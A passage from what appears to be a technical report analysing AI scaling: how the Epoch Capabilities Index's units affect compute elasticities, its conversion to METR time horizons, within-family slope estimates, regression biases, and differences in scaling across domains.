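Epoch AI describes the index as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This spacing comes from the assumption that scores on every benchmark follow a logistic curve. On that curve, going from 50 to 73 percent takes about the same increase in capability as going from 88 to 95 percent. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0 and 100 percent, on which going from 50 to 73 percent takes more than three times the increase in capability. The straight line fitted the scores about as well, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864 for the logistic curve.

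Another change of spacing fits exactly as well as the original. Let Z = e^Y and Δ = e^d. Then

σ(a(Y − d)) = Z^a / (Z^a + Δ^a)

Both sides predict the same score for every model on every benchmark. An analyst who started from the right-hand side would treat Z as capability and never encounter Y, and no benchmark result could prove that choice wrong. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as the exponential of the index, and using the index itself would therefore be equally justified.

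Taking the exponential of the index also doesn't remove its arbitrary scale. Multiplying the index by 23.8 raises its exponential to the power 23.8, which multiplies the elasticity by 23.8.

### One slope in several units

Ho and colleagues estimate a within-recipe slope of k = 0.168, averaged over three families of Llama models. With a fixed recipe, the original index rises by 0.168 for each unit of log compute, or 0.39 for each tenfold increase in compute. The table gives this slope in five units for a model at the level of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

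| Measure of capability | Effect of tenfold compute | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Original index | adds 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Public index | adds 9.2 | 0.03 |
| Exponential of the original index | multiplies by 1.5 | 0.17 |
| Exponential of the public index | multiplies by 10,000 | 4.0 |
| Time horizon | multiplies by 4.2 | 0.62 |

The elasticities differ by a factor of 130, although every row describes the same models. The first two also depend on the model's capability level. The elasticity of the original index is 0.06 at GPT-5's level, and it is undefined for a model whose capability equals WinoGrande's difficulty, because the index is zero there.

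Published elasticities can look incompatible just because they measure capability in different units. Cunningham and colleagues use an elasticity of 6.5 for the exponential of the public index, which is 39 times the slope of 0.168. Dividing 6.5 by 23.8 converts it to the original scale and gives 0.27, about 1.6 times the slope. At least part of this remaining difference arises because their regression includes models with different recipes.

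### Converting the index to a time horizon

The last row of the table uses a measure developed by METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR records how long skilled people take to do each of a set of software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. Unlike the index, this measure has a natural zero, and changing from minutes to hours does not affect its elasticity.

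Ho and colleagues took the models that METR had measured and fitted a straight line from the index to the logarithm of the time horizon:

time horizon = exp(3.69·Y − 4.58)

The result is in minutes. GPT-4, with an index of 1.60, gets 3.8 minutes, and GPT-5 gets about three hours. Substituting Y = k log C + b, where b depends on the recipe, makes the time horizon proportional to C^(3.69k). Its elasticity is therefore

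3.69 × 0.168 = 0.62

Using ten times as much compute multiplies the time horizon by 10^0.62, or about 4.2, and doubling the time horizon takes about three times as much compute. The constant −4.58 doesn't affect either result.

The same calculation works on the public scale. Under the original formula, the time horizon doubles with every 4.5 public points, close to the 5 points Epoch AI reported when it launched the index. At 5 points per doubling, the elasticity would be 0.55.

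Ho and colleagues fitted the line to about 60 percent of the models and used the rest for validation. They report an R² of 0.85 for the logarithm of the time horizon. Among the 18 single benchmarks with enough data to compare, the median R² was 0.62, so the index is a better predictor than a typical benchmark. But successive models have improved on nearly every measure, and any two measures that rise together will be highly correlated. The high R² therefore does not show that raising the index through compute alone would lengthen the time horizon at the rate the fitted line implies.

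*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* repeats the exercise with newer models and finds an R² above 0.99. The fit predicted a time horizon of 40.3 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, although the longest task in METR's collection took 30 hours. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* reports that the line soon had to be refitted, because Anthropic used 11 evaluations instead of 25 for Claude Opus 4.8 and all the index values shifted slightly. A conversion such as 3.69 therefore applies to only one version of the index. Future fits to the public index will also be partly circular, because Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now lists METR's time horizons among the inputs.

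A bigger problem is that a constant elasticity assumes every doubling of task length is equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Their simpler model lets difficulty be any increasing smooth function f of the logarithm of human time t:

log odds of success = ability − β·f(log t)

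Here β is a positive constant. They found that f is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI system than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their models also predicted held-out results better than the version in which f is a straight line throughout.

The consequence for the elasticity follows from setting the log odds to zero, which defines the time horizon H:

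elasticity of H to C = (rise in ability per unit of log compute) / (β·f′(log H))

Where f is flat, f′ is small, so a small gain in ability lengthens the time horizon a lot. If ability rises steadily with log compute, the elasticity is high for models with time horizons of a few minutes, such as GPT-4, and lower for models that can do tasks of several hours. The 0.62 figure averages over both, so it probably overstates the effect of more compute on recent models.

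A proportional error in the human times would not change the elasticity. If METR's engineers all took twice as long as typical professionals, for example, every time horizon would double. A percentage error that grew with task length would change the elasticity. METR had no valid human timings for 29 percent of the tasks and used an expert's figure instead.

### What stays the same in every unit

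The compute-equivalent gain of a better recipe does not depend on the unit. Let Y = f(C) for the old recipe and Y = g(C) for the new one. At compute C, the gain G is the number that satisfies

g(C) = f(G·C)

In words, the old recipe needs G times as much compute to match the new one. If we replace Y with h(Y), where h is increasing, the condition becomes h(g(C)) = h(f(G·C)). An increasing function gives equal results only for equal inputs, so the same G solves both equations.

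When the index is a straight line in log compute, the gain is e^(Δb/k), where Δb is the vertical distance between the two recipes' lines. Ho and colleagues' central estimates, Δb = 0.297 per year and k = 0.168, give a gain of about 6× per year. Both numbers are 23.8 times larger on the public scale, so their ratio and the gain stay the same.

For small changes, the split of capability growth between compute and the residual is also the same in every unit, because a new unit multiplies total growth, compute's contribution and the residual by the same λ. In the report's first example, capability tripled, compute quadrupled and the elasticity was 0.5:

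| | Capability Y | Capability squared |
|---|---|---|
| Total growth | 3 | 9 |
| Elasticity | 0.5 | 1 |
| Contribution of compute | 2 | 4 |
| Residual | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Compute's share of growth in logarithms | 63% | 63% |
| Compute-equivalent gain of the new recipe | 2.25 | 2.25 |

Squaring works exactly even for large changes because its λ is constant. With other functions, λ can vary, and the split then depends on whether the analyst adds the compute or the new recipe first.

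The unit also cancels in a product of elasticities that runs through capability. Suppose better models increase research effort R. Changing from Y to Z multiplies the elasticity of capability to compute by λ and divides the elasticity of R to capability by λ:

(elasticity of R to Z) × (elasticity of Z to C) = (elasticity of R to Y) × (elasticity of Y to C)

Cunningham and colleagues note this invariance when they estimate whether AI could sustain an acceleration in its own development. With their elasticity of 6.5 and a return to research effort of 1, it could do so if each extra index point raised research effort by at least 15 percent, which is 1 / 6.5. They compare this threshold with a fourfold speed-up reported by Anthropic's engineers, which is very likely an overestimate, over a period when Claude models gained 16 points. The speed-up is about 9 percent per point, and multiplying it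 by the elasticity gives 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56. On the original scale, the two factors become 2.1 and 0.27, and their product is again 0.56. The 15 percent threshold, however, applies only to one choice of anchors.

These results require the same measure throughout, because a factor estimated with Anthropic's index does not cancel against one estimated with Epoch AI's. The invariance applies to the quantities themselves, not to every estimate of them. For example, fitting a straight line to the exponential of the index would weight the strongest models more heavily and could give a different gain from the same noisy data.

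### The assumption of a single dimension

The index assumes that one number describes how capable a model is. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, that number predicts the scores well, with an average R² of 0.81. However, the errors are systematic. Claude models tend to do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several do worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Some of Google's Gemini models show the opposite pattern.

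Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by Greg Burnham, which found that two patterns accounted for most of the variation in essentially the same scores. One corresponds roughly to the index. Burnham calls the other "Claudiness", a combination of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

With two dimensions, the index becomes a weighted mixture of them, and its slope is a mixture of their slopes:

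k = w₁k₁ + w₂k₂

The weights w₁ and w₂ depend on which benchmarks the index includes. Adding many coding benchmarks would change k even if no model changed. Ho and colleagues tested how the choice of benchmarks affects a related quantity, measured progress over time, by randomly dropping benchmarks and refitting the index 100 times. Across the refits, the best models' yearly rise on the index had a median of 0.54 and a 95 percent range of 0.43 to 0.64.

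The compute-equivalent gain is also invariant only if capability has one dimension. The proof needs a single function h that converts one measure into the other for every model. No such function exists between coding and vision if some models are better than others at coding but worse at vision, so the same recipe can have a different gain in each.

### Superelasticity

The superelasticity of capability is d log ε / d log C, defined in the same way as for loss. Cunningham and colleagues need it because capability growth can slow while algorithmic progress speeds up, if each improvement in algorithmic efficiency raises capability by a smaller percentage than the last. Their best guess is that the superelasticity is close to zero, because the index has risen in nearly a straight line with log compute over many orders of magnitude. The slope of that line is the elasticity of the index's exponential,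 so a nearly constant slope implies a superelasticity near zero.

That reasoning is correct for the exponential of the index, but not for other units. If Y = k log C + b, then:

| Measure of capability | Elasticity | Superelasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Y | k / Y | −k / Y |
| e^Y | k | 0 |
| Exponential of e^Y | k·e^Y | k |

For GPT-5, the superelasticity of the index itself is −0.06 on the original scale and −0.03 on the public scale, while that of the double exponential is +0.17 on the original scale. A straight line on Epoch AI's graph is therefore compatible with falling, constant or rising elasticities.

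An analyst can make the superelasticity zero for any rising curve by defining a model's capability as the amount of compute that a reference recipe would need to match it. For that recipe, capability equals compute, so the elasticity is 1 at every scale and the superelasticity is zero, even if the index has almost stopped rising. A superelasticity near zero is informative only if the analyst has an independent reason for choosing the unit, such as the economic value of the work a model can do.

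The straight line may also owe something to changing recipes. On the invented benchmark in the previous section, the log odds of the chance-corrected score were 15(2.05 − L). Epoch AI rescales benchmark scores in the same way, so that guessing counts as zero, and its formula sets the log odds equal to a(Y − d). Combining the two gives

Y = d + (15 / a)(2.05 − L)

The index is then linear in loss rather than in log compute. The elasticity of e^Y is the elasticity of those odds divided by a, so it shrinks at the same rate, falling to less than a fifth of its initial value after a 10,000-fold increase in compute. The superelasticity of e^Y is −γ, or −0.178 with the constants from the Chinchilla replication.

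This calculation assumes that the log odds stay linear in loss for much stronger models, which no experiment has established. But it shows how the index could bend for any single recipe while released models stayed close to a straight line, because newer models also had better recipes. Cunningham and colleagues ask for post-2024 data covering a wide range of effective compute, so that researchers can measure the curvature directly.

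## Checking the derived elasticity against released models

Comparing released models gives an estimate of the effect of compute on capability that doesn't rely on loss. Within a single recipe, the public version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by roughly 4 to 5 points per unit of log compute (a factor of about 2.7), or 9 to 11 points for a tenfold increase. Regressions across models with different recipes give a higher slope, 5 to 6.5 points per unit, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better recipes. There is some evidence that the slope is smaller for the largest models, as the scaling law for loss predicts.

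### Why mixing recipes makes the slope steeper

The direct method is to plot every model's capability against the logarithm of its training compute and fit a straight line. This doesn't require estimating the loss floor or how loss maps to scores. The index suits this method because Epoch AI calculates it from benchmark scores alone, so a relation with compute can't be an artefact of the formula.

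The difficulty is the recipe. Suppose that each model follows

Y = k·log C + b

where k is the within-recipe slope and b, the height of the line, rises by s index points a year as recipes improve. A regression of Y on log C that leaves out b gives

pooled slope = k + s·δ

Here δ is how many years later models came out, on average, for each additional unit of log compute. The extra term is omitted-variable bias.

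The gap between the pooled slope and k depends on which models are in the sample. Ho and colleagues estimate k at 0.168 and s at 0.297 on the original index. Cunningham and colleagues cite a figure of four- to fivefold annual growth in training compute. In a sample of only frontier models, with growth of 4.5-fold a year, each additional unit of log compute goes with a release date eight months later. The pooled slope would then be 0.37, more than twice k. If every year's releases instead covered the same mix of sizes, δ would be zero and the pooled slope would equal k. Adding many small recent models to a sample can therefore lower the apparent effect of compute without changing the actual effect.

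### Slopes within one family of models

The obvious remedy is to compare models that differ in size but share a recipe. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto did something like this in a 2024 paper on "observational scaling laws". According to Ho and colleagues, they reduced models' benchmark scores to a few underlying components, which rose linearly with log compute within certain model families.

Ho and colleagues fit the equation above separately to three of Meta's model families, with four models in each. The slopes are 0.18 for the original LLaMA models, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, with an average of 0.168. Ho and colleagues leave out distilled models, which learn partly from a stronger model's outputs. A distilled model's training compute excludes the compute used to train the stronger model, so its capability looks too high for its compute.

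They are more suspicious of the estimate for the third family, Llama 3.1. Its slope is much lower than the others, and they know of no reason for this, since the smaller Llama 3.1 models were not distilled as far as they know. They keep the estimate because they have no strong reason to exclude it. With only three slopes to average, this choice affects the mean, which would be 0.19 without Llama 3.1.

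At 23.8 public points per original unit, the average slope becomes 4.0. That conversion assumes that refitting the index has not changed the spacing between weaker models. A way to test this is to take Epoch AI's 2026 scores for eleven models from the three families, calculate compute from Meta's published model sizes and token counts, and fit the lines again:

| Family | Slope on the original index | Converted to public points | Recalculated from 2026 scores |
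|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 4.3 | 5.3 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4.8 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| Average | 0.168 | 4.0 | 4.8 |

The recalculated slopes are about a fifth higher, probably because the newer fit spreads weak models further apart. Neither column is precise. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 runs from 89 to 105 points, which is about as wide as the gap between that model and the 70-billion-parameter version.

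### Where the estimate of 6.5 comes from

Cunningham and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 6.5, meaning that the public index rises by 6.5 points per unit of log compute, or about 15 points per tenfold increase in compute. They describe it as the slope of a regression of the index on log compute across models, using Epoch AI's data. They mention no control for release date or recipe, and their estimate is about as large as a regression without such controls would give.

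Ho and colleagues ran the same kind of regression as a check. Using every model with a compute estimate and no controls, they got a slope of 0.22 (95 percent interval 0.19 to 0.24), which they warn is biased upwards for the reason given above. In another check, they added release date to the regression. They report that capability rose by 0.37 a year at fixed compute and that the compute needed for a given capability fell twentyfold a year, which together imply a compute slope of about 0.12.

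| Regression | Original index | Public points |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, all models, with release date | about 0.12 | 2.9 |
| Ho and colleagues, each family separately | 0.168 | 4.0 |
| Ho and colleagues, all models, no controls | 0.22 | 5.2 |
| Cunningham and colleagues, all models, no controls mentioned | 0.27 | 6.5 |

Mixing recipes accounts for more than half of the gap between 4.0 and 6.5, and the newer version of the index accounts for most of the rest. If the refit stretched the pooled slope by as much as it stretched the family slopes, 5.2 becomes 6.2, and the remaining few tenths of a point could easily come from a different selection of models. On the current scale, the pooled estimate of 6.5 is about 1.4 times the within-recipe estimate of 4.8, rather than the 1.6 times that the simple conversion suggests.

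The lower number is better for Cunningham and colleagues' purpose, because their formula requires the effect of compute with everything else fixed. Replacing 6.5 with 4.8 would raise their threshold for a self-sustaining acceleration from 15 to 21 percent more research effort per index point. They would probably not object to a revision of this size. In a research note for METR (2026), two of them call the paper's calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

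Including the date in the regression doesn't make the lowest figure in the table, 0.12, a better estimate, because release date is a poor proxy for recipe. Ho and colleagues note that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. With a slope of 0.168, a fivefold cut in compute should have put GPT-5 0.27 points below Grok 4 on the original index, but it scored 0.14 points higher. The difference in recipe was therefore worth about 0.41 points, or well over a year of average progress, yet a date variable would treat the two models as almost identical.

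### Time horizon and compute

The same method works for the time horizon. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, compared models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. For most of the data they inferred time horizons from benchmark scores. For Llama they also ran METR's tasks directly, though less carefully than METR normally does. Their regression has 30 data points, a separate constant for each combination of family and benchmark, and one slope shared by all of them:

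log time horizon = constant for the family and benchmark + slope × log C

The shared slope accounts for 91 percent of the variation that the constants leave unexplained. However, the points level off at the top. Whitfill and colleagues suggest this is because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the smallest model is heavily overtrained and the largest is close to compute-optimal. To correct for this, they used the Chinchilla equation to predict each model's loss, then replaced its compute with the smallest amount that could have reached that loss. This raised the share of variation explained to 95 percent. Their elasticity estimate from the adjusted data is about 0.45, so ten times as much compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long.

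The correction lowers the slope as well as straightening the line. With the constants from the Chinchilla replication and 15 trillion training tokens, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 counts as having 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP instead of 7.2 × 10²³, while the 405-billion-parameter model keeps 94 percent of its compute. The largest model then has about 260 times the compute of the smallest, up from 51 times, so the same gain in capability is spread over a wider range of compute. The adjustment lowers the recalculated index slopes from 5.3 to 4.7 for LLaMA, from 5.5 to 4.3 for Llama 2 and from 3.5 to 2.5 for Llama 3.1, which reduces the average from 4.8 to 3.8.

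The meaning of a within-recipe slope is ambiguous. Meta's model families mostly vary the number of parameters and keep the training text fixed or nearly fixed. The unadjusted slopes therefore describe what happens when a developer uses extra compute only to make the model bigger. The adjusted slopes are the right ones for an analyst who wants the effect of scaling parameters and text together, along the compute-optimal frontier.

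The elasticity of 0.45 is lower than the 0.62 derived in the previous section, which multiplied Ho and colleagues' average slope by 3.69. Most of the difference comes from the choice of model families. Ho and colleagues get a slope of 0.15 for Qwen 2.5 when they include distilled models. Multiplying the slopes for Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 by 3.69 gives 0.44 and 0.55, so the index implies an elasticity of about 0.50 for the same two families.

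Whitfill and colleagues' data also contain a historical slope more than twice as large as 0.45. Between 2018 and 2025, OpenAI's total research compute, which includes experiments as well as final training runs, grew at nearly the same rate as the time horizon of its models, so the historical elasticity is close to one. Whitfill and colleagues base their forecasts on this ratio rather than 0.45. In their model, better algorithms come from experiments that need compute, so a slowdown in compute growth also slows algorithmic progress. This use of the historical slope is consistent, but it assumes that compute, not researchers, limits algorithmic progress.

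### Separating compute from the developer

Some developers get more out of the same compute than others. If those developers also train the largest models, a control for release date isn't enough. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, addressed this with data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They measured capability as the log odds of a correct answer on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, after correcting for guessing. Their regression is

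log odds = constant + β·log₁₀ C + period effect + developer effect + residual

The regression uses three periods of roughly a year or less. It estimates a separate effect for each of ten major developers and puts the remaining developers into three groups by average model size. Across all 809 models, β is 0.789, so ten times more compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.2. Dividing β by ln 10 (about 2.3) gives 0.34 as the elasticity of the odds with respect to compute.

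| Models in the regression | Number | Log-odds gain per tenfold compute (standard error) | Elasticity of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 809 | 0.789 (0.192) | 0.34 |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.885 (0.142) | 0.38 |
| Major developers, below median compute | 61 | 1.096 (0.240) | 0.48 |
| Major developers, above median compute | 61 | 0.467 (0.116) | 0.20 |

These numbers aren't directly comparable with the index slopes, because a tenfold increase in compute changes the log odds by a different amount on each benchmark. They are still useful for checking the method, since they compare models from the same developer and period.

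A developer effect doesn't hold the recipe fixed, though. After the regression accounts for developer, period and compute, models at the 90th percentile of the major developers' residuals are still 41 times as compute-efficient as those at the 10th, so the same company evidently uses very different recipes. β is too high if a company's biggest models also get its best data and most careful post-training, and too low if the company puts its best efficiency work into small models. Mertens and colleagues find weak signs of the second pattern. Developers with smaller models tend to be more efficient, but the relation is not statistically significant.

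The sample is also smaller than it looks. Most of the models are fine-tuned versions of other models, and Mertens and colleagues assign each one the training data of its base model. On the public leaderboard that supplies most of their data, 770 models come from 211 base models. Many data points therefore have the same compute and differ only in later tuning.

The period effects also bear on confounding by release date. Relative to the first period, which ended in September 2023, the effect is 0.702 in the second period and 0.692 in the third, so nearly all the shared progress on this benchmark among these mostly open models came before mid-2024. The MMLU-Pro boundary that Zhang and colleagues fitted to the same leaderboard was also stable. Release date adds little bias to a pooled slope when recipes don't change, but it would add more for mathematics, where Zhang and colleagues' boundary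 kept moving over the same months.

Mertens and colleagues also tested whether β changed over time, as it would if new recipes made compute more productive. The estimate rises from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the third, but the increase is smaller than its standard error.

### A smaller slope at larger scale

The loss route can be tested against released models. If the index is linear in loss, as the invented benchmark in the previous section implied, its slope against log compute should shrink as the reducible loss approaches zero.

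Llama 3.1 gives the cleanest comparison because all its sizes were trained on the same text. From 8 to 70 billion parameters, its score on the current index rises by 10.1 points, or 4.7 per unit of log compute. From 70 to 405 billion, it rises by 3.5 points, or 2.0 per unit. The Chinchilla replication's equation predicts that loss falls by 0.092 nats in the first step and 0.037 in the second, so the slope should halve; it fell by 57 percent. The score gain per nat of predicted loss reduction is similar in the two steps, at about 110 and 94 points.

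This may also explain Llama 3.1's low slope, which puzzled Ho and colleagues. The older families used between about 4 × 10²² and 8 × 10²³ FLOP. Llama 3.1 starts at about 7 × 10²³ and ends near 4 × 10²⁵, where there is less loss left to remove. The same equation predicts that its average slope is 23 percent lower than the older families', and in the recalculated figures it is 35 percent lower. If this explanation is right, Llama 3.1 is not an outlier, and the average of 0.168 mixes two ranges of compute that have different slopes.

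The evidence is weak, since it rests on three models, and Epoch AI's interval for the smallest model is 104 to 121 points. The original LLaMA models show a milder bend. Llama 2 doesn't help settle the question, because its 34-billion-parameter model scores slightly below the 13-billion-parameter one. But two other data sets also show a bend. In Mertens and colleagues' split, β for the larger models is less than half that for the smaller ones, a difference of more than two standard errors. And when Whitfill and colleagues let the elasticity of the time horizon vary with compute, it declined, and the share of variation explained rose from 95 to 97 percent.

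Each result also has less interesting explanations. In Mertens and colleagues' sample, the models whose compute is a guess are among the larger ones, and errors in those guesses flatten the slope by themselves. Whitfill and colleagues call their own evidence of curvature weak. Even so, a single slope of 4 to 5 points is probably too high for models above 10²⁵ FLOP, perhaps by a factor of two.

The curvature affects forecasts considerably. Whitfill and colleagues estimated that a slowdown in OpenAI's compute growth would delay the first model with a one-week time horizon by two years under a constant elasticity and by seven years under the declining elasticity.

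### Biases to check for

Compute and release date rise together (collinearity), so small changes to a regression can change the slope a lot. Ho and colleagues' estimate drops from 0.22 to about 0.12 when they control for release date. An analyst should report the slope with and without this control, and say how much compute varies among models released at about the same time.

Undisclosed compute has become a bigger problem since 2024. Cunningham and colleagues describe training-compute data for later models as scarce. Random errors in log compute flatten the slope, and a date control makes this worse. If log₁₀ C has a standard deviation of one, roughly the spread in Mertens and colleagues' data, and a typical estimate is wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the estimated slope is 19 percent too low. If the date also explains half of the variation in compute, errors make up more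 of the remaining variation, and the slope is 31 percent too low. This may be one reason why the regression with a date control gives a smaller slope than the within-family estimates. Errors can also make the relation between compute and capability look stronger than it is. This happens when someone guesses a secretive company's compute from how good its model seems, because the guess already assumes a strong relation.

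Mertens and colleagues rely on the website LifeArchitect.ai for the compute figures of 16 large proprietary models, including GPT-4.5, listed at about 10²⁷·⁶ FLOP. They repeated the analysis without these models and found the same broad pattern. The strongest remaining model, DeepSeek-V3, used about 10²⁵·⁸ FLOP, so the repeated analysis provides little evidence about the top of the compute range.

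Distillation makes small models look too capable for their training compute, which lowers the slope. It is hard to exclude because companies often don't say whether they used it. For example, Ho and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's o3 may have learned partly from GPT-4.5. They class Qwen 2.5 as distilled and leave it out of their main estimate, whereas Whitfill and colleagues chose it because they thought it had very little distillation. Adding Qwen 2.5 lowers the average slope only from 0.168 to 0.163, but the effect could be larger in a pooled regression with hundreds of small models.

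Reasoning models can instead make the estimated elasticity too high. They are both recent and mostly large, so the compute coefficient in a pooled regression includes part of the new method's effect. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Mertens and colleagues exclude reasoning models. When they add back the ten in their data, they find that the progress of the best models depends less on scale.

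Developers may also train on material that resembles the test questions. Ho and colleagues tested for this by calculating the index twice, once from benchmarks whose results major companies publicise and once from benchmarks they ignore. Models scored 0.12 points higher on the publicised set, a difference that chance could easily produce. If the difference were real, and the strongest models had the full 0.12 points while the weakest had none, then over a thousandfold range of compute the slope would be too high by only 0.017, a tenth of Ho and colleagues' average. The slope could also be too low, because Epoch AI reports some evidence that developers of open models, many of which are small, optimise harder for benchmarks. Comparisons within one model family largely avoid the problem, provided that every size had the same exposure to such material. Zhang and colleagues looked for leaked questions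 from a 2025 mathematics competition and found no clear evidence that leaks had inflated the scores of frontier models.

Finally, the published models are a selected sample. Epoch AI concentrates on models that might be at the frontier, and its current method includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 10 and 90 percent. A small model has to be unusually good for its compute to pass that filter, which flattens the slope. Companies may also shelve large training runs that disappoint, which would steepen it. No regression on released models can correct for undisclosed runs, but a developer could correct for them by publishing results for all its runs with one recipe, including the failures.

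## Estimating the elasticity separately for each domain of capability

More compute improves some abilities faster than others, but few published comparisons isolate that effect. Most mix training recipes, cover different ranges of compute or use units that don't match. The best controlled evidence is that factual knowledge gains more from extra parameters and code gains more from extra text, but this doesn't show which of the two has the higher elasticity.

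### What a fair comparison needs

To compare mathematics with science, for example, an analyst needs to test the same models on both subjects. Otherwise, a difference in training recipes can look like a difference between subjects. Both estimates should also cover the same range of compute and use scores well above guessing and well below the maximum, because accuracy changes little with compute at either end of its S-shaped curve.

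Finding a common unit is harder. The Epoch Capabilities Index appears to supply one, because Ho and colleagues fit a separate slope a and difficulty d for each benchmark. Their formula then converts a score on any benchmark into index points:

Y = d + (log odds of the score) / a

But this conversion removes much of the difference that the analyst wants to measure. Suppose the log odds rise twice as fast on a mathematics test as on a science test as models improve. Both scores are fitted to a single capability, so the mathematics test gets a slope twice as steep. Dividing by that slope makes progress in the two subjects look equal. A difference would remain only if compute and better recipes contributed to the two subjects in different proportions.

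Human working time is a more independent unit because the time people need for a task doesn't depend on any model's score. For loss, analysts can compare the exponents on reducible loss.

### Science questions and competition mathematics

*Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) compared released models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in a collection of competition mathematics. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, accuracy on GPQA Diamond rose by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training compute. Most models below that threshold scored close to chance. On MATH Level 5, accuracy rose by about 17 points for the same increase, with much more scatter. Both trends exclude OpenAI's o1 and other top models whose training compute was unknown.

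Mathematics seems to respond about 40 percent more strongly in these figures, which don't adjust for guessing. GPQA Diamond offers four answers to each question, so a model that guesses scores 25 percent and has only 75 points left to gain. Guessing earns almost nothing on MATH Level 5, which has no answer choices. The table converts both slopes for a model that scores 40 percent.

| Measure | GPQA Diamond | MATH Level 5 |
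|---|---|---|
| Points per tenfold compute | 12 | 17 |
| Points per tenfold compute, corrected for guessing | 16 | 17 |
| Elasticity of accuracy | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Elasticity of accuracy, corrected for guessing | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Elasticity of the odds, corrected for guessing | 0.43 | 0.31 |

Correcting for guessing nearly eliminates the gap in points and reverses the order of the elasticities. The order reverses because a score of 40 percent on GPQA Diamond falls to 20 percent after the correction. If both corrected scores were 40 percent, the elasticities of corrected accuracy would be 0.17 and 0.18.

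The comparison between domains also depends on which models are used. In Epoch AI's table of results, going from the 70 to the 405 billion parameter version of Llama 3.1 raised the score from 45 to 51 percent on GPQA Diamond and from 39 to 45 percent on MATH Level 5, a gain of six points on each. The GPQA scores have a standard deviation of two to three points, so the true slopes could still differ, but this family shows no sign of a steeper slope in mathematics.

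Recipes affect the mathematics trend. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1-70B used almost the same compute but scored 58 and 39 percent on MATH Level 5. Across three generations of Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter models, the score rose from 19 to 58 percent while compute grew sixfold. That is a slope of 50 points per tenfold increase in compute, about three times the overall trend. Denain's two figures are therefore historical slopes and weak evidence of a difference between the subjects.

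### Knowledge and code

Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, avoided the problem of mixed recipes by training their own models. They trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, then looked for the size with the lowest loss on the correct answers in 19 datasets of factual questions and code. The best model for factual questions was larger than the best model for general text and trained on less text, while the best model for code was smaller and trained on more.

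The training text might have caused this, since 58 percent of it was rich in facts and only 20 percent contained code. Roberts and colleagues therefore varied both shares at the smallest budget, taking code from 11 to over 80 percent and factual text from 22 to 85 percent. Increasing the share of text relevant to a skill made a larger model optimal for that skill. But when the two shares were equal, the optimal model was still larger for factual questions than for code. Roberts and colleagues suggest that facts are harder to compress.

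Two domains can have different best model sizes but the same elasticity. In the Chinchilla equation, the best size grows as compute to the power β/(α+β), while the frontier exponent is αβ/(α+β), which stays the same if α and β are swapped. The best size grows as C^0.57 if α is 0.3 and β is 0.4, and as C^0.43 if the values are swapped, but reducible loss falls as C^(−0.17) in both cases.

The difference matters more when a developer spends extra compute on only one input. Extra parameters should help knowledge more than code, and extra text should do the reverse. Meta's model families mostly vary the number of parameters, so slopes within them are probably too high for knowledge relative to code.

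This effect is small near the optimum. Roberts and colleagues found that the choice of validation text changed the best model size by more than 30 percent at the smallest budget and by more than 10 percent at the three largest. But with the Chinchilla replication's constants, a model 50 percent too large for its budget has only about 1 percent more reducible loss.

### Task length in different domains

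Very different tasks can be compared by how long they take people to complete. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates time horizons on benchmarks outside METR's own collection of software and research tasks. In mid-2025, the best models had time horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more in science questions, mathematics contests and programming, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. Time horizons for using ordinary programs and websites were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The time horizon of Tesla's self-driving software doubled only about every 20 months.

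AI can therefore be weak in a domain and still improve quickly in it. Computer use was about two years behind the other domains, but it wasn't falling further behind. Poor tools may explain part of the gap, since OSWorld, which introduced a computer-use benchmark, found inaccurate mouse clicks in 75 percent of failed examples.

These rates are per year, not per unit of compute. When two tests cover the same models, the growth of compute cancels, and the ratio of the growth rates equals the ratio of the historical slopes. For example, a time horizon that doubles every three months has twice the historical slope of one that doubles every six. This comparison doesn't work for self-driving, because Tesla trains its own models and its compute may have grown at a different rate. The ratio also can't separate the effect of compute from that of better recipes.

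The estimates are also rough, because where only an overall benchmark score was available, METR had to assume how quickly success falls with task length. METR could check this assumption on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, and there it overstated the growth of the time horizon.

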